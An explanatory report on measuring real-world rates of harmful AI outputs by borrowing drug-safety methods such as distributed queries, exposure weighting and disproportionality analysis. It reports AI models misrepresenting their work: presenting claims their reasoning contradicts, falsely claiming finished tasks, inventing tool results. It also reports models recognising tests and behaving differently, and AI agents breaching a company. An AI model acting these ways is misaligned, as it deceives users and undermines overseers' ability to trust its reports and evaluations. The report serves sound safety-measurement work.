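# Estimating real-world rates of harmful AI outputs without pooling user data

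## Why the rate is hard to measure and what drug safety offers

The rate of harmful AI outputs is the number of harmful things a deployed model writes or does, divided by a stated denominator, such as all its responses, or all conversations or users in a week. An output counts as harmful if it meets a written definition, which investigators must set before they start counting. The definition might cover encouraging self-harm, or something more mundane, such as falsely claiming to have searched the web. With reliable rates, a company could check whether a new model behaves worse than the old one, and a regulator could compare different companies' products.

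Tests before release mostly measure something other than the rate of harmful outputs in real use, and many organisations hold the records of that use and have decent reasons not to share them. Researchers who study the side effects of medicines faced much the same problem with medical records. They made a lot of progress by sending the question to each record holder instead of collecting the records in one place. So far, this approach has only been proposed for AI.

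### What tests before release leave out

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why ordinary safety tests poorly predict how often a model will misbehave in use. A test suite covers only the uses its writers thought of. Its prompts are often difficult or adversarial by design, so the failure rate on them reflects an unrepresentative sample of traffic. Models can also often recognise a test, which may change their behaviour.

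The team measured the last of these. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts, some from real ChatGPT traffic and some from tests, and asked it to sort them. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Much of the difference was in formatting, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. A monitor that read the model's reasoning found it explicitly considering that it was under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests (tests for deception, cheating and the like) and in 0.018% of real traffic.

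OpenAI keeps a set of tests built from real prompts that earlier models failed on. For types of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, those tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is about chance. The figure is rough because there were few comparisons. Williams and colleagues still want such tests for finding severe failures, where it matters whether a model can fail that way at all.

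Frequency matters because AI models are used so heavily. In real traffic, GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. A billion responses at that rate would contain about 352,000 instances. That fault is fairly harmless, but a catastrophic one could be far rarer and still happen. Williams and colleagues consider a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures, but a random sample of one million would have roughly a 90% chance of containing none. Counting events that rare takes an enormous number of real records, quite possibly more than one company has for the use in question.

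### Who holds the records

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sets out who receives usage data under different commercial arrangements. A business's software can use a connection called an API to send requests to a model that runs elsewhere. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

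| Arrangement | Example | Who holds the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs its own application | ChatGPT | OpenAI, which is developer, host and application provider at once |
| A business builds an application on a developer's model through an API | Duolingo Max, built on GPT-4 | The business, and also the model's host, which processes the same data |
| A cloud company hosts another developer's model | Mistral Large on Microsoft's Azure | The cloud company, and the businesses that use the model through it |
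| Someone downloads open weights and runs them | Llama 2 on rented or private machines | Whoever runs the model |

In the last arrangement, the developer sees nothing. If the weights run on privately owned hardware, the hosts may be thousands of small operators whom nobody could realistically survey.

Even a developer that studies its own traffic may see only part of it. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect customers, but they also remove most business use and much of the agentic work, where a model takes actions as well as writing text.

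### Why nobody can simply pool them

Privacy is the first obstacle to copying all these records into one database, because people type personal details into prompts and expect them to stay private. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that all five chatbot providers it compares make some version of a "no sale" commitment, under which they do not transfer user data for third parties' independent commercial use. They do share data with contractors, sometimes for safety auditing, within limits set by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A research database would not be a sale, but it would expose intimate conversations to another organisation and give attackers another target.

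Business customers also expect confidentiality from their supplier. Commercial rivalry is another obstacle. Stein and colleagues point out that figures on which industries or regions use a model could show competitors gaps in the market.

Some users pool their own records. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people chose to share for payment through the data company Measure Protocol. This bypasses the AI companies and covers two of them at once. But people who agree to share their chat history for money are probably not typical users, and anyone misusing a model has a strong reason not to take part.

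### How drug safety met the same problem

Pharmacoepidemiology, the study of how medicines are used and what they do in large populations, exists partly because clinical trials are too small to find rare side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials, a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of never appearing. Lakhan (2026) notes in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System* that trials are also short and their participants less varied than the patients who eventually take the drug.

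The oldest safeguard for drugs already on sale is to collect reports of adverse events. By Lakhan's count, doctors, patients and manufacturers had sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 32.8 million reports by March 2026. Epidemiologists call this passive surveillance, because the regulator waits for someone to come forward. Reports can reveal a possible problem, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because many events go unreported and the reports don't include a reliable count of how many people took the drug. The FDA rules out estimating incidence from them in its *Drug Adverse Event Overview*.

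In active surveillance, investigators count adverse events in existing records of everyone who took the drug, whether or not anyone complained, so the rate's numerator and denominator come from the same records. These records were divided among insurers and hospitals, each of which had only its own.

In the United States, the push came from the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (*110th Congress Public Law 85*), which required the government to build an active surveillance system from sources such as Medicare data, insurance claims and pharmacy purchases. The act set goals of 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012, and it barred the disclosure of individually identifiable health information. It did not require the records to stay where they were, and its definition of "data" even mentions files that allow pooling.

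The case for leaving records in place came largely from experience. *Learning to Share Health Care Data* (Weeks and Pardee, 2019) traces it to a vaccine safety project that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began in 1990 with several large health maintenance organisations, which provide both insurance and care. That project pooled a limited set of data centrally, but when a research network of such organisations turned to cancer, it needed so much personal information that pooling became much less attractive. In 2003 the network published a common data model instead. The model was a fixed layout of tables and codes into which every organisation converted its own records, so that a program written once could run at all of them.

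The FDA's system borrowed from that layout. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008, ran a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, and opened the full Sentinel System in February 2016, more than eight years after the law. The database now spans 500.1 million patient identifiers from 2000 to 2024, according to *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, a 2025 review. (Identifiers are not people. Someone who changes insurer may have two.)

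Sentinel is a distributed network of organisations that hold health records, called data partners. Each partner keeps its records behind its own firewall in the common data model. A coordinating centre writes a program that answers one question and sends it to all the partners (a "distributed query"). Each partner runs the program on its own records and returns summary results, such as counts of patients and events, which the centre combines. For *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women*, 15 data partners ran one standard tool and sent back only summaries. Some projects also share individual records. Two insurers ran a Sentinel-style query to find patients for a trial on prescribing in Alzheimer's disease. Under the trial's protocol, *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, they share individual records, stripped of identifiers, with a university for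 the final analysis.

### Where the parallel holds and where it is weak

Measuring harmful AI outputs is structurally similar to monitoring drug safety. In both fields, the events are rare, and the organisations that hold the records already keep them to run their businesses and compete with one another. Weeks and Pardee credit common data models with making research possible across competing organisations. That is encouraging for AI, though health insurers, unlike AI developers, were not being asked to reveal how safe their own products are.

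AI developers can also assign conversations at random to two of their own models and compare them directly, an option that Sentinel lacks. Doctors choose drugs to suit patients, so people on one drug may be sicker to begin with than people on another, and a raw comparison of side effects mixes the drug's effects with those differences. Sentinel's analysts mostly have to adjust for this confounding afterwards. A developer can't assign users at random between its model and a rival's, so comparisons between companies are still subject to confounding.

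Recognising the event is much harder in AI. An insurance claim carries a diagnosis code, which is imperfect but countable, whereas a chat log contains only text, so a grader (a person or, at this scale, usually another model) has to read each response and decide whether it meets the definition. The grader's finding is also one step further from injury than a diagnosis is. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which describes a method for detecting psychological risk factors in chatbot responses, cautions that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual user. One person may ignore dangerous advice, while another may follow it and end up in hospital, with a record that no AI company sees. A rate of harmful outputs is therefore more like a rate of wrongly filled prescriptions than a rate of poisonings. It is still worth measuring because the output is the part the developer controls.

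The product also changes quickly. A pill can keep the same formula for decades, whereas the OpenAI study covers four model deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than from one deployment to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and other adjustments complicate that comparison. An AI network would have to work in weeks where Sentinel can take months, and any rate it reported for a model would need a date. The large volume of AI use should help it work that quickly.

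Perhaps the most serious difference is that an AI company would be running the query on its own product. Sentinel's main list of partners consists of insurers, hospital systems, universities and data companies, among them Aetna, Humana, Kaiser Permanente and HCA Healthcare. It includes no drug manufacturers, so the organisation counting the injuries generally has no product to defend. OpenAI would run the query because it hosts ChatGPT and holds the logs, but it also makes and sells ChatGPT, so it would have an interest in a low answer. Cloud companies and business customers could partly check the result, but only for the traffic that passes through them.

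### What exists for AI so far

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known network that sends one query to several AI companies and combines their counts. Nobody seems to have published a worked-out design for one either.

The closest existing arrangement is a voluntary agreement under the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, member companies share information about ways to bypass a model's safeguards, about attackers, and about dangerous capabilities, through a channel meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The *Progress Update* does not list harm rates or usage logs among the information shared. Still, the agreement suggests that rival developers can set up a lawful channel for sensitive material when they want one.

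A second body may follow. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026) described a plan by the three companies for a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Such a body could in principle act as a coordinating centre, though the reports don't indicate that anyone plans this.

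Most formal proposals are for passive surveillance. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a government-run system in which reporting is mandatory for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser ones. Some places already require reporting, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) finds that these rules do not reliably reveal incidents. When OpenAI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, for example, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

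Stein and colleagues come closer to the Sentinel idea by proposing that governments regularly gather aggregate figures from AI companies, much as the UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment providers. The figures would include the total volume of model use and its breakdown by industry, region and purpose. These would mostly supply the denominator of a harm rate. For the numerator, somebody would still have to decide which outputs count as harmful and find them in the same records.

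## Define the harmful output, the denominator and the sample size

Suppose two companies agree to count "dangerous responses about suicide". One company's graders count a short story about a character's suicide, and the other's don't. One company also excuses responses that include a helpline number, while the other counts them. One rate could then be several times the other even if the models behaved identically, and nobody outside could tell why, because the conversations stay with the companies.

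### Writing a definition that two companies would apply alike

One company's content policy is a poor basis for a shared definition. Some of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked at OpenAI, such as "disallowed sexual content", depend on what OpenAI allows. When Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared 15 models from four developers in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, they set OpenAI's categories aside because developers permit different content. They instead asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Using another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking of the 15 models. But a different definition could change every model's rate without changing the ranking, so this shortcut doesn't help much for estimating rates.

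The nonprofit Transluce came closer to what a network would need. It worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours, then applied the same definitions to 77 variants of models from eight developers, in simulated conversations with users in crisis. But Transluce did all the grading itself, and nobody seems to have tested whether two companies applying the same definitions to their own logs would get matching answers.

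Scoring each behaviour separately also helps with mixed responses. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur together. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and still supply the suicide-related writing they asked for. Graders who must give a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" have to weigh one behaviour against the other, and two graders will probably weigh them differently.

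The definition of a harmful output should depend only on records that every data partner has. For example, OpenAI counts a "fabricated fact" when the model presents something as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise. A business that uses the model through an API generally can't see that reasoning, so it couldn't apply OpenAI's definition.

Harmful outputs should be graded on a severity scale with examples. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, graded Claude.ai conversations from "none" to "severe". For "reality distortion potential", failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or fabricating information is severe. Their grader came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can still confuse moderate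 with severe. Partners should therefore return a count for every level, so that the result doesn't depend on one boundary.

It also matters whether the user asked for the harmful content. OpenAI's two "wrongdoing" categories cover compliance with requests, but a model can reinforce a delusion without being asked. Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That makes sense for a study of whether AI disempowers its users, but a study of help with crime would need those conversations. It seems better to keep all conversations and record in a separate field whether the user requested the harmful content.

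Graders also need to know how much text to judge. Williams and colleagues labelled only the final response in each sampled conversation. Sharma and colleagues judged whole transcripts, and some of the patterns they found would be hard to see in a single response, which might look harmless on its own. In one pattern, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages for a user across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the user sent them more or less verbatim.

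Putting these choices together, a definition might read as follows (this is an illustration, not one that a company is known to use):

> Count a response if it gives instructions, encouragement or practical help for suicide or self-harm to a user who has already shown signs of being at risk. Count it whether or not the user asked, and even if the request was framed as fiction or the response also offers support. Read everything before the response and nothing after it. Record the severity. Do not require evidence that the user acted.

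A network should test its definitions on a sample of each partner's own records, because even carefully worded definitions can give misleading results on new data. Anthropic let three outside research groups ask questions about Claude's usage data, with Claude answering each question for every conversation, and the results were sensitive to phrasing. The groups tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the conversations themselves. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

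Reviewers will disagree about some outputs however the definition is worded. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether responses were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### A harmful output, a user in distress and harm in the world

OpenAI's publication also contains probably the best-known figures on sensitive conversations, and they are easy to misread. They are estimates from October 2025.

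| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe users rather than ChatGPT's outputs. At 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size at the time, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, but ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. The two suicide figures also count different things, because the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

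OpenAI published only relative changes in its rate of bad responses. It estimated that an update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave no starting rates, so the 65% reduction could be from 10 per 100,000 to 3.5 or from 1,000 per 100,000 to 350.

Other measures also mix up the user's behaviour with the model's. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide. Counting banners would measure what people talk about. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, severe "value judgment distortion potential" means that the user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI, so it mainly describes the user. Their reality distortion measure is closer to a measure of harmful output, because its levels describe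 what Claude does.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that conversations had led to harm in the world, such as users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, or who acted on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to report it.

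A survey can detect effects that never appear in a log. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Surveys suit common, gradual effects, but a survey of 2,000 people will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

### Choosing the denominator

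Suppose a company finds 1,000 harmful responses in one week's records, which cover 100 million responses in 10 million conversations by 1 million users. The harmful responses fall in 800 conversations and reach 400 users. The rate is then 1 per 100,000 responses, 8 per 100,000 conversations or 40 per 100,000 users.

All three are correct, and comparing them shows how concentrated the harm is. If the 1,000 harmful responses had been distributed at random, they would have reached almost 1,000 different people. They reached 400, an average of 2.5 each, which suggests that something about those users or their conversations repeatedly leads the model to produce them.

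| Denominator | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | How often does the model produce a harmful output? | Misses harm that builds up over many responses |
| Conversations | How often does a conversation go wrong at some point? | Rises as conversations get longer |
| Users in a week | What share of people encountered the harm that week? | Rises with heavier use, and one person may have several accounts |
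| Agent tasks | How often does a delegated job include a harmful action? | A task may take one step or hundreds |
| Agent hours | How much harm comes from an hour of running an agent? | A faster agent does more in an hour |
| Occasions on which the harm was possible | How does the model behave when the danger arises? | Somebody must define and find the occasions as well |

The agent rows are proposals, since there seems to be no established practice for either. The choice of denominator makes a big difference for agents. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If 1 call in 100,000 does damage, and a task takes 300 calls, about 1 task in 330 includes some damage.

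The last row often gives the most alarming number. Suppose the 1,000 harmful responses all gave unsafe help with self-harm, and 0.05% of the 100 million responses were to messages that showed signs of suicidal thinking. The model then responded to 50,000 such messages and gave a harmful response to 2% of them. A regulator who wants to know how many people are affected needs the user rate, while a developer trying to fix the model probably learns more from the 2%.

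The harmful outputs and the occasions they are divided by have to come from the same records. Williams and colleagues found 5.6 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 from GPT-5, and OpenAI counted 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, as showing suicidal signs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about one in nine, but this doesn't establish how often the model failed. The GPT-5 figure covers only the "Thinking" version and a filtered part of ChatGPT traffic, and some of the unsafe responses may have answered messages that OpenAI didn't count.

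### Weighting outputs by how many people see them

Most chatbot responses have one reader. Others have many: a search engine may show one AI-written answer to thousands of people, and an agent may send one email to a whole mailing list. Social media companies already have a measure for this. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content that breaks a given policy:

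$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of times people saw item $j$ that day, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The numerator adds up the views of violating items, and the denominator adds up all views. The formula weights items by views because an item posted once may get a million views or none.

To apply the formula to AI, suppose a search engine has 1,000 AI-written answers, which people view a million times in a day. If one answer is harmful and gets 50,000 of those views, the rate per answer is 0.1%, but the exposure-weighted rate is 5%. For private chats, every $C_j$ is 1, so the formula gives the ordinary rate per response.

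### What published company rates leave out

Williams and colleagues published actual rates of harmful outputs, which is still unusual. These are some of their figures for GPT-5.4, from ChatGPT traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026.

| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Presents as true something that its reasoning indicates is false | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it hasn't | 259.1 |
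| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 206.8 |
| Produces disallowed sexual content | 110.2 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |

Rates from other developers are scarce. The main one is from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of them, or roughly 1 in 1,300.

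That is 76 per 100,000, compared with OpenAI's 5.2 for delusions with GPT-5.4. These rates don't show that Claude was 15 times worse, because Anthropic's is per conversation and OpenAI's is per response. Anthropic's definition also includes fabricated information. OpenAI's closest category for that has a rate of 322.3, and using that rate would reverse the comparison. The models, months and users also differ.

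Both studies also leave out a lot of traffic. OpenAI's figures omit its own employees' chats, as well as the opted-out users, Temporary Chats and business traffic already mentioned. Anthropic's figures cover only consumer use of Claude.ai. Detection tools can have the same gap. Anthropic says its tools for detecting child sexual abuse material that users upload run on its "first-party services", which wouldn't include Claude when it's hosted by a cloud company.

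When traffic drops out of both the count and the denominator, the published rate can be accurate for what remains and still be wrong for the company as a whole. If $s$ is the share of responses that the records cover, the overall rate is

$$r = s \cdot r_{\text{covered}} + (1 - s) \cdot r_{\text{missing}}$$

Suppose the records cover 60% of responses and show 4 harmful ones per 100,000. The overall rate is 2.4 per 100,000 if the missing 40% contains no harmful responses, and 10.4 if it contains 20 per 100,000.

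It's hard to guess which way the error goes. People may use Temporary Chats for subjects they don't want on record, which would make the rate in those missing chats higher. Business traffic may involve fewer personal crises but more false claims about finished work. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. The rate was less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. Adding a large block of business coding traffic would lower the overall rate without any change in the model.

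A worse error is to include traffic in the denominator without searching it for harmful outputs. A company that searches only its consumer chats, then divides the harmful outputs it finds by all the responses it served, will report a rate that is too low. Data partners can often count responses they aren't allowed to read, so they should return the number of responses they graded and, separately, the number they couldn't examine, by type of traffic.

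### How many records the count needs

Suppose graders examine $n$ randomly chosen responses and find no harmful ones. The true rate might still be above zero. If it is $p$, each response has a $1 - p$ chance of being harmless, and the chance that all $n$ are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

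For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no events in 100,000 responses, the rate is probably below 3 per 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to calculate that a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event in 100,000 samples.

One event is enough to show that a harmful output occurs, but estimating its rate to within about 20% either way takes around 100 events, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root.

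| True rate | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one event | Samples to expect 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

The published studies fall near the middle of this table. If GPT-5.4's self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 comes from all of the roughly 700,000 sampled conversations, it represents about 26 events, with a 95% range of about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's rate was 5.0, or around 10 events in about 200,000 conversations, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

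Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to 10 new types at once. With 700,000 samples, the smallest rate they could count on detecting was 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three alone would have given 1 in 233,000.

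The rule also assumes independent samples and a grader that misses nothing. Harmful responses cluster among particular users, as in the example of the 400 people, so 300,000 responses from a few thousand heavy users provide much weaker evidence than 300,000 from different people. A grader that misses half of the harmful outputs would double the limit to $6/n$.

Several companies can get more samples by pooling their results. If ten data partners each grade 300,000 responses and find nothing, each can rule out only rates above about 1 in 100,000, but together they can rule out an average rate above about 1 in a million. The 1-in-a-million limit applies only to the average, so one partner's rate could still be several times higher.

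The other way is to sample more heavily where harm is likely. Pinterest uses a risk score to make suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, then weights each sampled item to cancel out that extra chance. It never uses the score to decide whether an item breaks the policy.

Suppose a chatbot produces 10 million responses and a lightweight filter marks 100,000 of them as risky. Graders read 10,000 of the risky responses and 10,000 of the others, and find 50 harmful ones in the first sample and none in the second. Because they read a tenth of the risky responses, each of the 50 stands for 10, so the estimate is 500 harmful responses, or 5 per 100,000. At that rate, a simple random sample of 20,000 would contain one harmful response on average.

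But the method's accuracy depends on how well the filter marks harmful responses. By the rule of three, if graders find no harmful responses among 10,000 unmarked ones, the rate among unmarked responses could still be as high as 30 per 100,000, six times the estimate for all responses. Dobi and colleagues monitor a related loss of precision with an "effective sample size", which shrinks when a few items carry very large weights. Here it is about 10,200, although the graders read 20,000 responses.

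## Work out what user reports and incident lists can tell

Grading enough records to estimate the rate of a rare harm requires access to the logs and a lot of work. User reports take far less work to collect, and they can describe harms that nobody thought to define in advance. Drug regulators have collected similar reports for decades, so there is good evidence on how reliable they are for estimating rates.

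### Why a count of reports is not a rate

If nobody reports the same harmful output twice, the number of reports is

$$R = N \times r \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of uses, $r$ is the rate of harmful outputs per use, and $f$ is the share of harmful outputs that someone reports. If reports about a chatbot double in a month, people may be using it twice as much, its rate of harmful outputs may have doubled, or users may have become twice as likely to report them. The company knows $N$, but outsiders usually don't. To learn $f$, someone has to count the harmful outputs another way, and that count already gives the rate.

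Researchers have measured $f$ for medicines, and it is low. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared official reports with a thorough search for the same reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Estimating cases from reports would mean multiplying by about 6 at the low end of that range and by 50 at the high end. Even very serious reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of episodes reached the national reporting programme.

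Comparisons between products would still work if $f$ were the same for all of them, but it can differ a lot. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues, 2026) uses the health records of about 5 million people in the Valencia region of Spain. It compares the cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, found in those records within 42 days of a Covid vaccination with the cases reported to the regional centre.

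| Vaccine type | Cases in health records | Cases reported | Records, per 100,000 doses | Reports, per 100,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoviral (AstraZeneca, Janssen) | 18 | 11 | 1.57 | 0.96 |
| mRNA (Pfizer, Moderna) | 51 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

In the reports, the syndrome was 11 times as frequent after the adenoviral vaccines, but in the health records it was 2.8 times as frequent. Dividing both reported rates by the overall reporting rate of 27.5% doesn't fix this. It gives 3.5 and 0.3 per 100,000, while the rates in the health records were 1.57 and 0.55. Correcher-Martínez and colleagues suggest that people paid more attention to the adenoviral vaccines, which had already caused alarm over rare blood clots. (They didn't check the diagnoses by hand, so some of the unreported cases may not have been the syndrome.) People would probably also be more likely to report harmful outputs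 from a chatbot that had just been in the news over a user's suicide.

Publicity can also change $f$ for a single product from one month to the next. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found an average of 6 reports of adverse reactions a month before any press coverage, and 79 a month while television news covered the switch. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug. Some of those patients may really have felt worse, so the publicity may have increased harm as well as reporting.

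Duplicate reports also inflate the count. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had to remove 4.1 million duplicate rows from the 24.8 million in the FDA's database. One widely shared screenshot could prompt hundreds of people to report the same AI conversation.

Many harmful AI outputs also give the user no reason to complain. Someone who sees a chatbot apparently run a web search can't easily tell that it only used its browser tool as a calculator. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed may be pleased with the answer. Pinterest offers the closest thing to a test of this, because it measures how often people see violating content and also collects user reports. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. They note that some users don't report content they went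 looking for, and that rare categories get too few reports to monitor.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug-safety analysts often work without a denominator by checking whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. They call this disproportionality analysis. The example below applies it to an invented database of 10,000 reports about AI models.

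| | Reports of bad medical advice | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $a$ = 40 | $b$ = 960 | 1,000 |
| Other models | $c$ = 180 | $d$ = 8,820 | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{40/1{,}000}{180/9{,}000} = 2$$

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists common thresholds for a signal: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Model A meets all three, with a chi-square of about 16.

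Now suppose that a news story sets off a wave of reports, while every model goes on behaving exactly as before.

| What the publicity adds | Medical advice share, Model A | Medical advice share, other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 reports of self-harm responses by Model A | 40 of 2,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 reports of bad medical advice by Model B | 40 of 1,000 | 1,180 of 10,000 | 0.3 |
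| 9,000 reports of self-harm responses by Model B | 40 of 1,000 | 180 of 18,000 | 4.0 |

The middle two rows hide the signal about Model A's medical advice. The bottom row exaggerates it and can also create false signals. The new reports double the total for other models, which halves the share of that total for every harm except self-harm. If Model A's PRR for invented quotations was an unremarkable 1 before the story, it is now 2.

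Surges on this scale do happen. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients in France reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, equal to 42% of all those collected in a year. Most of these reports involved a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox, which had received heavy media coverage.

Lawsuits can do the same. Qi and colleagues studied reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of these reports for the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, which was the subject of mass litigation. The drug's reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the PRR, was 157.9 in all reports but 6.33 in reports from health professionals. Reports about tenofovir and a few other drug groups also made other drugs look safer. For 34 drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, the ratios should have been near 1, but their median was 0.16.

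Masking this severe may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. That is only mildly reassuring for AI, because the databases are small and many harms would be rarely reported.

The analyst's choices also affect which signals appear. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) ran seven versions of the analysis on the World Health Organization's database. One version used only American reports, for example, and another used only serious cases. They tested 399 pairs of a drug and an event, of which 165 were real side effects and 234 were not. For almost 60% of the pairs, some versions gave a signal and others didn't. With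 the reporting odds ratio, only 37 of the 165 real side effects gave a signal in all seven versions.

The disagreement was informative, because real side effects gave a signal in a median of five versions of the analysis and false ones in a median of none. Khouri and colleagues therefore want analysts to register their protocol in advance and publish several versions. If an AI company could choose a single version to publish, it could often find one that showed no problem with its product.

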